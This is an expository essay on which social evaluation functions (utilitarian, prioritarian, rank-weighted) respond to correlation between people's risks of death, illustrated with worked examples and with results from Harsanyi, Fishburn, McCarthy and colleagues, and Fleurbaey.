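# Which social evaluation functions are sensitive to correlation between individuals' risks

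## What changes when people's risks are correlated?

A social evaluation function is a rule that ranks policies by what they may do to everyone's well-being. Moral philosophers and economists (who usually say "social welfare function") use these rules to compare policies with uncertain results, such as a flood barrier or a safety standard for aircraft. As Adler explains in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, the analyst converts each possible outcome of a policy into a list of numbers, one for each person's lifetime well-being, and then ranks the lists.

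The most common measure of risk to life is the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of everyone's individual chance of dying. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this sum does not reflect whether the deaths would be clustered or whether some people bear more of the risk than others. Clustering depends on the correlation between people's risks. Two people's risks are positively correlated if the two die together more often than they would if their risks were independent, and negatively correlated if they die together less often. A change in correlation alone does not alter anyone's chance of death, so it does not alter the expected number of deaths. Theories of social evaluation differ on whether such a change should affect the ranking of policies and, if so, in which direction.

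An example from the economist Thomas Schelling, quoted in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), shows how large the difference can be. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Suppose everyone on the defective aircraft dies. If the family flies together, there is a one in four chance that all of them die; otherwise, they all survive. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one of them will die. Either way, each person faces a one in four risk of death, and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought they should fly together.

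### Two people and one coin

The smallest case has two people and a fair coin. *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) takes three policies of this kind from earlier work by Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler. The paper's numbers are incomes, but here they represent well-being, with 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead. The two people are called Ann and Bob.

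| Shared fate | Ann | Bob | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 2 |

| Split fates | Ann | Bob | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1 |

| Bob certain to die | Ann | Bob | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A personal prospect is one person's chances of each level of well-being, considered apart from what happens to anyone else. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 or 0 under both shared fate and split fates. Under split fates, Bob lives on tails instead of heads, but his chances are the same because the coin is fair. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but shared fate leads to either no deaths or two, while split fates always lead to exactly one.

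The case in which Bob is certain to die and Ann is safe also has a toll of exactly one, but their prospects differ. Comparing it with split fates tests whether equal chances matter. Everyone's chances stay the same between shared fate and split fates, so that comparison tests for correlation alone. The two comparisons are easy to confuse. The economist Peter Diamond's well-known complaint that a policy can deny someone a "fair shake", which Mongin and Pivato discuss in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, concerns equal chances and does not by itself imply any view about correlation.

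Independent risks fall between shared fate and split fates. If separate coin tosses decide Ann's and Bob's fates, both survive with probability ¼, exactly one dies with probability ½, and both die with probability ¼. Each person's prospects and the expected toll are the same as in the other two cases. Compared with split fates, half of the probability has moved from one death to none and two, in equal parts. Any increase in correlation between two people moves probability in this way, because with the expected toll fixed, extra probability of two deaths must come with the same amount of extra probability of none. That is why, as Bernard and colleagues prove, a higher correlation between two people, a higher chance that they die together and a more variable death toll are equivalent when each person's risk is fixed.

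Rheinberger and Treich use this kind of spreading to define catastrophe aversion, which is a preference for the policy whose death toll is less spread out when the expected number of deaths is the same. They illustrate it with the practice of keeping the President and Vice President of the United States off the same aircraft. Suppose each flight has a 1% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. If the two travel together, both die with probability 1%. If they travel separately, the chance that both die falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one dies rises to 1.99%.

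The correlation between two people's risks can range from −1 to +1 only when both risks are exactly ½, as with the coin. In an example from Bernard and colleagues, one person's risk of death is ½ and the other's is ¼. The correlation is highest when the safer person dies only if the other does too, which gives two deaths with probability ¼, one with ¼ and none with ½. It is lowest when they never die together, which gives one death with probability ¾ and none with ¼.

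### The fixed-well-being assumption

All of this assumes that each person's well-being in the tables, whether they are alive or dead, does not depend on who else dies. If Ann lives, her well-being is 1 whether or not Bob dies. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) assumes more generally that individual utilities refer only to personal situations. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) model life-saving policies on the assumption that a person's utility in each state, alive or dead, depends only on their own wealth (the utility of being dead may reflect a bequest).

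Without the assumption, shared fate and split fates would offer different prospects. Suppose grief for Bob took 0.2 off Ann's well-being. Split fates would then give Ann an even chance of 0.8 or 0, and anyone who preferred shared fate might do so merely because it is better for Ann. Schelling gave a similar reason for his advice to the family, arguing that flying together nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement. The worry about the President and Vice President also concerns harm to other people, but those people are not in the table. Fleurbaey handles this second complication by including everyone relevant in the population, future generations if need be. The assumption is plainly false of most families, and some philosophers have deeper reasons to doubt it, but we need to grant it to isolate the effect of correlation.

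### Larger groups

If n people each face the same risk p of dying, the expected number of deaths is np whatever the correlation between their risks. The variance, which measures how far the death toll tends to fall from that average, does depend on the correlation. Each person adds 1 to the toll if they die and 0 if they survive, and this contribution has variance p(1−p). If the risks are independent, the variances add up to np(1−p). If everyone lives or dies together, the toll is n times one person's contribution, which multiplies the variance by n² and gives n²p(1−p). In general, if every pair of people has the same correlation ρ, the variance is np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ].

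If ten people each face a 10% risk of death, the expected number of deaths is one. The table also includes the opposite extreme, in which a lottery picks exactly one of the ten to die.

| Ten people, each at 10% risk | Variance | No deaths | Exactly one | Two or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery picks one | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent risks | 0.9 | 34.9% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 1 in 10 billion |
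| Shared fate | 9 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

If everyone shares the same fate, it is much more likely that everybody dies, and also much more likely that nobody does, than if their risks are independent. The variance of the death toll is also larger, by a factor equal to the number of people. For example, if a million people each face a 10% risk of death, the toll will almost always be within about 1% of 100,000 when the risks are independent, but will be either zero or a million when everyone shares the same fate.

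Three people's risks cannot all be perfectly negatively correlated with one another. If Ann lives exactly when Bob dies, and Cara also lives exactly when Bob dies, then Ann and Cara live or die together. But the number of deaths can still be fixed in larger groups. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2009), in *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity*, imagine four passengers on a sinking boat and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, in which case exactly two passengers die, or let all four aboard and accept an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and all four die. Each passenger's risk of death is one half under both plans.

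With three or more people, the correlations between pairs do not fully determine how the risks depend on each other. Bernard and colleagues give a case equivalent to this one. Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Ann dies if the first lands tails, Bob dies if the second lands tails, and Cara dies if the two coins differ. Each of them has a risk of one half, and every pair of risks is uncorrelated, as if all three were independent. Yet two people die with probability ¾ and nobody dies with probability ¼, so all three can never die together. With three independent coins, all three would die one time in eight. The variance of the number of deaths is 0.75 in both cases. For groups of more than two, "correlation" is therefore shorthand for dependence in general.

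Everyone's personal risk and the probability of each possible death toll don't together determine who might die together. Gajdos and colleagues describe a factory where an accident may kill everyone on a shift, and compare rosters for five workers. The rosters give each worker the same risk and give the same probabilities of no deaths (½), one death (¼) and three deaths (¼). But a worker who can die only alone under one roster can die only with two colleagues under another. On many views this difference doesn't matter, because when people are otherwise alike, the value of an outcome depends only on how many survive. If f(k) is the value of an outcome with exactly k survivors, the expected value of f(k) is the same for all these rosters.

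### Columns first or rows first

A full description of a policy gives the probability of every possible combination of fates. Statisticians call this a joint distribution. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, call it a lottery and observe that it determines each individual's prospect. The individual prospects do not determine the lottery, since shared fate, split fates and independent coins are three different lotteries with the same pair of prospects. A social evaluation function is correlation-neutral if it is indifferent between two policies whenever each person's prospect is the same under both. Otherwise it is correlation-sensitive, and may favour or disfavour shared fates.

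To rank policies, an evaluator must reduce each table to a single number, starting with either the columns or the rows. On an ex ante ("before the event") view, the evaluator uses each column to calculate that person's expected well-being, then combines these figures across people. On an ex post ("after the event") view, the evaluator uses each row to value the whole outcome in that state of the world, then combines these values across states, weighting each by its probability.

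The order can change which policy someone favours. In an example from Gajdos and Maurin, workers in two sectors earn $1000 a month. Opening the country to trade would leave wages in one sector unchanged and move those in the other to $1500 or $600, depending on foreign demand. If the odds are even, the exposed workers' expected wage rises to $1050 and nobody else's falls, so someone who starts with the columns and does not mind risk much will favour trade. Someone who starts with the rows and cares mainly about the lowest wage will oppose it, because trade cuts the lowest wage to $600 when demand is weak and leaves it at $1000 when demand is strong.

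A value function is additively separable if it is a sum of terms, each depending on one person's well-being alone. The plain sum of well-being is an example. A rank-weighted view, which weights each person's well-being by their position in the distribution, is not separable. Mongin and Pivato give a two-person rule that puts a weight of ¾ on the worse off and ¼ on the better off. Under this rule, Ann's well-being counts three times as much when Bob is better off than she is as when he is worse off, even if her own level stays the same.

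Prioritarianism keeps the separable form and gives extra weight to the badly off in another way. *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as ranking outcomes by applying a strictly increasing and strictly concave function, g, to each person's well-being and summing the results. The square root is one such function. The logarithm is another, but it is undefined at zero, so it does not fit a scale on which death is 0. Because g is strictly concave, equal increases in a person's well-being add less and less to the sum. A benefit therefore counts for more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off others are.

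Adler and colleagues give formulas for three views that recur in the debate. Here, πₛ is the probability of state s, and uᵢ(s) is person i's well-being in that state.

| View | Value of a policy |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Σᵢ Σₛ πₛ uᵢ(s) |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | Σᵢ g( Σₛ πₛ uᵢ(s) ) |
| Ex post prioritarianism | Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ g( uᵢ(s) ) |

Utilitarianism gives the same total whether we first calculate each person's expected well-being or first add up everyone's well-being in each state. For prioritarians, it matters where g is applied. The ex ante formula applies g to each person's expected well-being, which favours people with poor prospects. The ex post formula applies it to the well-being each person ends up with, which favours people who fare badly. Suppose Ann is the only person, she has an even chance of 1 or 0, and g is the square root. The ex ante formula then gives √0.5, or about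 0.71, and the ex post formula gives ½√1 + ½√0, which is 0.5.

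## Which views ignore correlation, and why?

Utilitarianism, ex post prioritarianism and ex ante prioritarianism are all correlation-neutral, but for two different reasons. Utilitarians and ex post prioritarians add up value person by person within each outcome and then take the expectation, and correlation doesn't affect the expectation of a sum. Ex ante prioritarians calculate each person's expected well-being before combining anything, which discards all information about who lives or dies with whom.

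### Adding across people, then taking expectations

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the things added together are correlated. Suppose an evaluator applies some function v to each person's well-being and adds up the results to get the value of an outcome. The expected value of a policy is then

Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ v(uᵢ(s)) = Σᵢ Σₛ πₛ v(uᵢ(s)).

Both sides add up the same terms in the table, the left row by row and the right column by column. Each column total depends only on one person's prospect, so two policies must have the same value if each person's prospect is the same under both. Utilitarianism is the case where v(u) = u, and ex post prioritarianism is the case where v is the concave function g.

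In the coin example, we can turn shared fate into split fates by moving Bob's survival from heads to tails. The value of the heads outcome falls by v(1) − v(0) and the value of the tails outcome rises by the same amount. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the changes cancel. They might not cancel if the value of Bob's survival depended on whether Ann survives, but an additively separable value function rules that out.

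Prioritarians care most about the badly off, but they are indifferent between split fates, where somebody is always worse off than somebody else, and shared fate, where nobody ever is. They give Bob's death extra weight because his well-being is low, and it is equally low whether Ann is alive or dead.

### Taking expectations, then combining people

An ex ante view assigns a policy the value F(U₁, …, Uₙ), where Uᵢ is person i's expected well-being and F is some rule for combining these figures. Ann and Bob each have an expected well-being of ½ under both shared fate and split fates, so any F gives the two policies the same value.

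F therefore does not have to be a sum. An ex ante egalitarian might add up expected well-being and subtract a penalty for the gap between Ann's figure and Bob's. That rule is not separable, but there is no gap under either policy and so no penalty. Someone who ranked policies only by the lowest expected well-being would be neutral too. The two-person rank-weighted rule with weights of ¾ and ¼ makes the point most clearly, because we can apply it either way round:

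| View | Shared fate | Split fates | Bob certain to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex post prioritarianism (g = square root) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarianism (g = square root) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Rank-weighted, ex ante | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rank-weighted, ex post | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Applied ex ante, the rank-weighted rule gives ½ under both of the first two policies, because each person's expectation is ½. Applied ex post, it gives split fates only ¼, because in each state one person has 1, weighted by ¼, and the other has 0. It gives shared fate ½, the average of 1 on heads and 0 on tails.

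Rheinberger and Treich identify non-separability as the property that makes ex post views sensitive to catastrophe. The restriction to ex post views is necessary because some non-separable views are not sensitive to correlation. The two rank-weighted rows in the table use the same non-separable rule, but only one gives shared fate and split fates different values.

Some economists prefer a hybrid, which Adler and colleagues describe as a weighted average of an ex ante value and an ex post value. Changing only the correlation doesn't affect the ex ante value, so a hybrid that gives the ex post value some weight is sensitive to correlation exactly when the ex post value is. An average of ex ante and ex post prioritarianism is therefore neutral to correlation, while an average of their rank-weighted versions is sensitive to it.

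### Cost-benefit analysis and three benchmark functions

Adler and colleagues work out what these formulas imply for policies that reduce the risk of death. In their model, a policy determines each person's wealth and their probability of survival, pᵢ. Let aᵢ be person i's well-being if alive with that wealth, and dᵢ their well-being if dead. They use utilitarianism and the two forms of prioritarianism as benchmarks, and each can be written as a sum of individual contributions. The last column of the table applies them to ten people who each face a 10% risk of death, with a well-being of 10 if alive and 0 if dead, where g is the square root function.

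| Benchmark function | Person i's contribution | Total for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | pᵢaᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ | 90 |
| Ex post prioritarianism | pᵢg(aᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ)g(dᵢ) | 28.5 |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | g(pᵢaᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)dᵢ) | 30 |

The totals are on different scales, so they can't be compared across rows. Each person's contribution depends only on their own wealth and chance of survival, so each total is the same whether a lottery picks one of the ten to die, their risks are independent, or all ten share one fate. Adler and colleagues give a version of this example with any number of people and an equal number of states of the world. One person dies in each state under the first policy, and everyone dies in a single state under the second. All three benchmark functions rank the two policies equally.

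Standard cost-benefit analysis also ignores correlation. For each person, the analyst finds the sum of money that, if added to their wealth in every state of the status quo, would be as good for them as the policy. The analyst then adds up these sums. Each sum depends only on that person's own wealth and risk, so correlation between people's risks doesn't affect the total. Suppose the ten people have wealth of 100 each, their well-being if alive is the square root of their wealth, and a policy would remove the 10% risk entirely. The sum x for one person solves 0.9√(100 + x) = 10, so x is about 23.5 and the policy is worth about 235 in total.

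Rheinberger and Treich explain that regulators usually simplify by multiplying the expected number of deaths by a standard "value of a statistical life", which was about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency when they wrote. Removing the risk to Ann and Bob is then worth $8 million in all three coin cases. If regulators instead used what each person would pay, the value could be very different when Bob is certain to die, since he might give everything he has to avoid it. Shared fate and split fates would still have the same value as each other. Rheinberger and Treich also point out that the best-known models in climate economics, such as DICE, use a utilitarian function and are therefore neutral about catastrophe in this sense.

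The four methods all ignore correlation, but they differ in how they treat a person's initial risk. Adler and colleagues show that cost-benefit analysis and ex ante prioritarianism value a given reduction in risk more when the person starts out in more danger, other things equal, while utilitarianism and ex post prioritarianism do not. This sensitivity to initial risk can look like a preference for catastrophe. Suppose Ann faces a 20% risk of death and Bob none, and a policy would give each of them an independent 10% risk. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the chance that both die rises from zero to 1%, and the chance that nobody dies rises from 80% to 81%. An ex ante prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each person's expected well-being, with 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead, prefers the policy, by 1.897 to 1.894.

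The ex ante prioritarian favors the policy because it makes people's chances more equal, not because of the wider spread of deaths. If the two people facing 10% risks could never both die, the death toll would have the same probabilities as when Ann bears all the risk, and the ex ante prioritarian would still value the policy at 1.897.

### A test for life-and-death cases

An additive value function makes an expected-value view neutral. In life-and-death cases, the converse is also easy to prove. Suppose a planner maximises the expected value of the outcome and is impartial about which people survive. If people are otherwise alike, the value of an outcome depends only on the number of survivors, k, so we can write it as f(k).

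Now suppose that k people are certain to survive, that Ann and Bob each have an even chance, and that everyone else is certain to die. If Ann and Bob share one fate, there will be either k + 2 survivors or k, with equal probability, and the expected value is ½f(k+2) + ½f(k). If their fates are split, there will be k + 1 survivors for sure, and the value is f(k+1). Everyone's personal prospect is the same in the two cases. A correlation-neutral planner must therefore be indifferent, which means that

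f(k+2) + f(k) = 2f(k+1).

We can rearrange this as f(k+2) − f(k+1) = f(k+1) − f(k), so each extra survivor adds as much value as the one before. Since k can be any number from zero to two less than the population, f must be a straight line. If the planner thinks survival is good, they therefore rank policies by the expected number of survivors. We derived, rather than assumed, that the value of an outcome is a sum over people.

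Ex post prioritarianism also passes this test. If k of n people survive, its value is k·g(1) + (n − k)·g(0), which is linear in k with slope g(1) − g(0). So when people are otherwise alike, ex post prioritarians and utilitarians rank life-and-death policies the same way, however much extra weight prioritarians give to the badly off.

If f is not a straight line, the way it bends determines which pattern of risk the planner prefers. When f is convex, each extra survivor adds more than the last, f(k+2) + f(k) is greater than 2f(k+1), and the planner favours shared fates. When f is concave, each extra survivor adds less and the planner disfavours them. For Ann and Bob alone:

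| Value function | f(0), f(1), f(2) | Shared fate | Split fates |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (straight) | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| k² (convex) | 0, 1, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank-weighted, ex post (convex) | 0, ¼, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| √k (concave) | 0, 1, 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 |

A dislike of shared fates can be represented by a cost that is convex in the number of deaths or, equivalently, by an f that is concave in the number of survivors, so interpreting a function's curvature requires knowing whether it counts losses or survivors. Meyer and Strulovici (2011), in *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions*, count losses when they discuss regulators who think the damage from bank failures grows disproportionately as more banks fail, and they represent this view with a convex cost function.

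A function can also be concave at some numbers of survivors and convex at others. Suppose there are three people, and a planner awards one point for each survivor, one more if anybody survives and one more if everybody does. The values of f from zero to three survivors are then 0, 2, 3 and 5. If Cara is certain to die, the planner prefers that exactly one of Ann and Bob survives, which gives 2, over an even chance that both live or both die, which gives an average of 1.5. If Cara is certain to live, the planner prefers the even chance, which now gives an average of 3.5 instead of 3. Because the planner's attitude to correlation can change in this way, we need to check f at each value of k that a policy makes relevant.

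The test works for any pattern of risk, not just fair coins. Suppose a small probability α is moved from the outcome in which only Ann survives to the one in which both do, and another α from the outcome in which only Bob survives to the one in which neither does. Ann's and Bob's chances of survival stay the same. If k others survive in all four outcomes, the expected value changes by α[f(k+2) + f(k) − 2f(k+1)], which is positive for a convex f and negative for a concave one. *Beyond Correlation* (Meyer and Strulovici 2013) uses shifts of this kind as its basic steps. If a series of them leads from one pattern of risk to another, every convex f ranks the second pattern higher and every concave f ranks the first higher.

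For some pairs of patterns there is no such series, and then the convexity of f does not determine which pattern a planner prefers. One such pair is the earlier two-coin arrangement for Ann, Bob and Cara, in which one person survives with probability ¾ and all three do with probability ¼, and an arrangement with three independent coins. A planner who cares only whether everybody survives has a convex f (0, 0, 0, 1) and prefers the two-coin arrangement, by ¼ to ⅛. A planner who counts only survivors beyond the first also has a convex f (0, 0, 1, 2) but prefers three independent coins, by 0.625 to 0.5. Meyer and Strulovici's 2011 paper shows that all convex functions agree when the number of survivors has the same average under both patterns but is more spread out under one. The averages are equal here, but neither distribution is a spread of the other.

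### More than two levels of well-being

Life and death are only two levels of well-being, but the result holds for any number of them. Let V(x, y) be the value of an outcome in which Ann has well-being x and Bob has y. Choose some level b as a baseline and set V(b, b) to zero. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives (x, y) on heads and (b, b) on tails. The second gives (x, b) on heads and (b, y) on tails. In both, Ann has an even chance of x or b, and Bob has an even chance of y or b, so a correlation-neutral planner who maximises expected value must be indifferent. That means

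V(x, y) = V(x, b) + V(b, y).

The first term on the right depends only on Ann's well-being and the second only on Bob's, so V is additively separable. For larger groups, we can repeat the argument and separate out one person at a time. If the planner is also impartial, everyone's term is the same function v of their well-being, and the value of an outcome is Σᵢ v(uᵢ).

This is a standard theorem in decision theory, where it usually concerns different attributes of one person's life instead of different people. Peter Fishburn proved it in his 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*. He needed only special pairs of gambles and did not have to assume that the value function is continuous, but he did assume that every level of one attribute can occur together with every level of the others. Meyer concludes in *Interdependence in Multivariate Distributions* that an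 expected-value function must be non-separable to reflect an attitude to correlation.

The theorem leaves the shape of v open. A linear v gives utilitarianism and a concave v gives ex post prioritarianism, so correlation neutrality is compatible with both. The ex ante Pareto principle, a stronger requirement, does bear on the choice between them. The theorem also doesn't make ex ante prioritarianism additive across outcomes, because ex ante prioritarians don't maximise the expected value of outcomes. They prefer split fates to a policy on which Bob is certain to die, although exactly one person survives in every state under both. An impartial planner who maximised expected value would assign f(1) to both policies and be indifferent.

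Fishburn did not think that rationality requires people to ignore correlation. In his 1968 survey *Utility Theory*, he called the assumption a simplifying one and said there was no common-sense argument for adopting it in every situation. His example is a choice between two gambles over dinner tonight and tomorrow. The first gives an even chance of steak on both nights or lobster on both. The second gives an even chance of steak then lobster, or lobster then steak. Each night's chances are the same under both gambles, but someone who enjoys variety will prefer the second, and that preference isn't irrational. How much this diner values steak tomorrow depends on what they eat tonight. Whether the moral value of Bob's survival can similarly depend on Ann's is a substantive question that the theorem doesn't settle.

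### Why a separable ranking of certain outcomes is not enough

So far, "additively separable" has described the value function whose expectation the planner maximises. A planner can be sensitive to correlation even if her ranking of certain outcomes is separable, meaning that some sum over people represents it. For example, the functions k, √k and k², where k is the number of survivors, all rank certain outcomes in the same order, and a plain sum represents that order. Yet a planner who maximises the expectation of k is neutral towards shared fates, one who maximises the expectation of √k disfavours them, and one who maximises the expectation of k² favours them.

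Two social evaluation functions can rank riskless outcomes identically even though only one is sensitive to correlation. If everyone's well-being is positive, multiplying people's levels together ranks riskless outcomes exactly as adding up their logarithms does. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 2 or 1. The expected sum of logarithms is the same whether they always get the same level or always get different levels. The expected product is 2.5 if they always get the same level (the average of 4 and 1) and 2 if they always get different levels.

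An expectation depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Squaring a sum, or taking its square root, preserves the order but changes the gaps, so the value of saving one person depends on how many others survive. Adler and colleagues call functions of this type "transformed". Evaluating a policy with them generally requires information about how people's risks are correlated.

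Even adding a condition about risk may not be enough. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, imagine someone who assigns a value of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy only, 1 to being wealthy only and 0 to being neither. This person prefers a higher chance of health whatever their wealth, and a higher chance of wealth whatever their health, so they can rank gambles on either good without knowing the level of the other. But if they have an even chance of each, the expected value is 2 when health and wealth are independent, 2.5 when they always come together and 1.5 when they never do.

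## Does respecting each person's prospects require ignoring correlation?

Under the ex ante Pareto principle, two policies are equally good if every individual's prospect is equally good under both, and one policy is better if it is better for some people and worse for none. Anyone who accepts the principle must be neutral about correlation. Suppose two policies differ only in how people's risks are correlated. Each person then faces the same prospect under both, and the policies are equally good for them as long as their well-being does not depend on who else dies. The principle therefore implies that the policies are equally good overall. The argument does not depend on how people or a planner weigh risks.

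### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi drew a much stronger conclusion by adding two assumptions about risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, had three premises:

1. Each individual ranks lotteries over social outcomes by expected utility.
2. The planner, on behalf of society, also ranks them by the expected value of some function.
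3. The planner's ranking satisfies the ex ante Pareto principle.

It follows that the social value of any lottery p is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

Mongin and Pivato distinguish what the two halves of the Pareto principle imply. The indifference half is enough to make social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it allows negative weights. Adding the preference half lets us choose positive weights. These premises don't make the weights equal, so reaching ordinary utilitarianism also requires assuming impartiality and having a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

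We can see why the result is a sum by taking Ann and Bob alone. By Pareto indifference, the social value of a lottery depends only on Ann's utility and Bob's. Now let a fair coin decide between two lotteries. Ann's utility for the combination is halfway between her utilities for the two lotteries, because she maximises expected utility, and the same is true of Bob and the planner. So when both people's utilities move halfway from one pair of values to another, social value also moves exactly halfway. This works for any other odds too. Only a function with no curvature behaves like this, which means a weighted sum plus a constant. (Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied several correct ones.)

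Economists have argued for decades about whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. As Mongin and Pivato explain, Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in it are just numbers whose expectation matches a person's ranking of lotteries, and they need not measure how well off the person is. Whatever the numbers measure, the sum is neutral toward correlation because each term depends on only one person's prospect.

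A planner who maximises expected value can't care strongly about correlation while departing only slightly from the Pareto principle. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the principle is nearly satisfied, social value is still close to a weighted sum of individuals' utilities.

### Neutrality without the Pareto principle

Although the Pareto principle implies neutrality, a neutral planner may violate the principle. Mongin and Pivato give a case with a fair coin and two policies:

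| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Each person's expected well-being | Sum of square roots in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 | 12 |
| Second policy | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

The first policy gives both people higher expected well-being. An ex post prioritarian who ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's well-being prefers the second, because that sum is higher whichever way the coin lands.

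The conflict would remain even without the inequality in the first policy, which always leaves one person far behind the other. Suppose Ann and Bob always got the same level, 9 or 81 under the first policy and 25 or 64 under the second. The expected totals would still be 12 and 13. The conflict would remain even if Bob did not exist, with totals of 6 and 6.5 for Ann alone. If expected well-being is the right measure of Ann's interests, the planner is more cautious with her well-being than those interests warrant. If Ann's own attitude to risk followed the square root, she would prefer the second policy too and there would be no conflict.

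Ex post prioritarianism can violate the Pareto principle only when there are more than two possible levels of well-being. When people are otherwise alike and the only possible outcomes for each are life and death, ex post prioritarians rank policies as utilitarians do, so they satisfy the principle.

### Anteriority

McCarthy and colleagues adopt neutrality itself as an axiom, which they call Anteriority. Under this axiom, two lotteries are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both. They describe it as a very weak form of Pareto indifference. For example, a sure ½ and an even chance of 1 or 0 have the same expected well-being, so the Pareto principle may require a planner to treat them as equally good. Anteriority does not require this, because they are different prospects.

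Their theorem combines Anteriority with two other axioms. Reduction to Prospects applies to lotteries under which everyone is certain to end up equally well off, and requires a planner to rank them as a single person's prospects would be ranked. Under Two-Stage Anonymity, the value of a gamble between two lotteries does not change when people swap places within one of them.

We can treat the policy on which Bob is certain to die and Ann is safe as a coin toss with the same result on heads and tails. Two-Stage Anonymity lets us swap Ann and Bob on tails, which turns the policy into split fates. Split fates and shared fate both give each person an even chance of survival, so by Anteriority they are equally good. Under shared fate, Ann and Bob always end up equal, so Reduction to Prospects ranks it as one person's even chance of survival.

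The same steps reduce any policy, for any number of people, to a single prospect, the one faced by someone with an equal chance of being each member of the population. The better policy is the one for which this prospect is better. If expected well-being determines which prospects are better, the result is utilitarianism. But McCarthy and colleagues prove their theorem without that assumption or any other part of expected utility theory. It holds however we rank prospects for individuals, even if some prospects are not comparable.

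Given this generality, a planner can rank certain outcomes as a rank-weighted egalitarian would and still be neutral about correlation. Suppose a prospect's value to a person reflects caution, so that a probability p of getting 1 instead of 0 is worth p², and an even chance is worth ¼. If Ann and Bob's levels are certain but unequal, the average prospect is an even chance of either level, and its value is ¾ of the lower level plus ¼ of the higher. This is the two-person rank-weighted rule, extended to risk in a way that is neither ex ante nor ex post. It gives shared fate, split fates and Bob's certain death the same value, ¼.

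The rule has a serious drawback, though, because it can rank a gamble below an outcome that is worse than any the gamble could produce. McCarthy and colleagues consider a coin toss between two outcomes, one with levels of −1 and 3 and the other with levels of −2 and 6. By the ¾ and ¼ weights, each outcome is as good as both people having 0, yet the rule gives the toss a value of −¼. It therefore ranks the toss below a certain −⅛ for each person, which is worse than either outcome. They prove that, if the ranking is complete and suitably continuous, avoiding this problem in populations of every size requires ranking individual prospects by expected utility. The theorem then again yields Harsanyi's sum.

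### Should a planner defer to people who lack information?

This rule violates a form of dominance, the principle that one policy is better than another if it leads to a better outcome in every state of the world. Fleurbaey bases his case against the ex ante Pareto principle on dominance. He imagines an adviser who knows the true state and agrees with the planner about which outcomes are better. If the planner could hear this adviser's recommendation, the planner should obviously follow it. When one policy is better in every state, the planner already knows what the adviser would recommend.

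His main example is a change in climate with two possible scenarios. In one, people at extreme latitudes gain and people at low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Either way, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than it would have been without the change. But nobody's expected well-being falls, because everyone might gain. An ex ante egalitarian, who looks only at expected well-being, therefore judges the change harmless, even though they know its result will be terrible.

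A two-person example shows the trouble for the Pareto principle most clearly. Suppose one policy gives Ann 4 and Bob 0 if a coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails, while another gives them 2 each for certain. Each person's expectation is 2 under both policies, so the principle implies that the policies are equally good. But if 2 each is better than 4 for one person and 0 for the other, the certain policy has the better outcome however the coin lands, so dominance implies that it is the better policy. Fleurbaey keeps dominance, arguing that Ann and Bob are indifferent only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, one would favour the gamble and the other would oppose it, and he thinks informed preferences should take precedence over uninformed ones.

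Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve develop the argument with a medical case in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2012). Two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment, at a well-being of 0.8. A second medicine would give one boy perfect sight, at 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. The second medicine gives each boy a higher expected well-being, 0.825. But Teresa is an egalitarian, and if she knew which boy would do badly under the second medicine, she would choose the first for his sake. Because she would make this choice whichever boy it was, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now, without finding out which boy it is.

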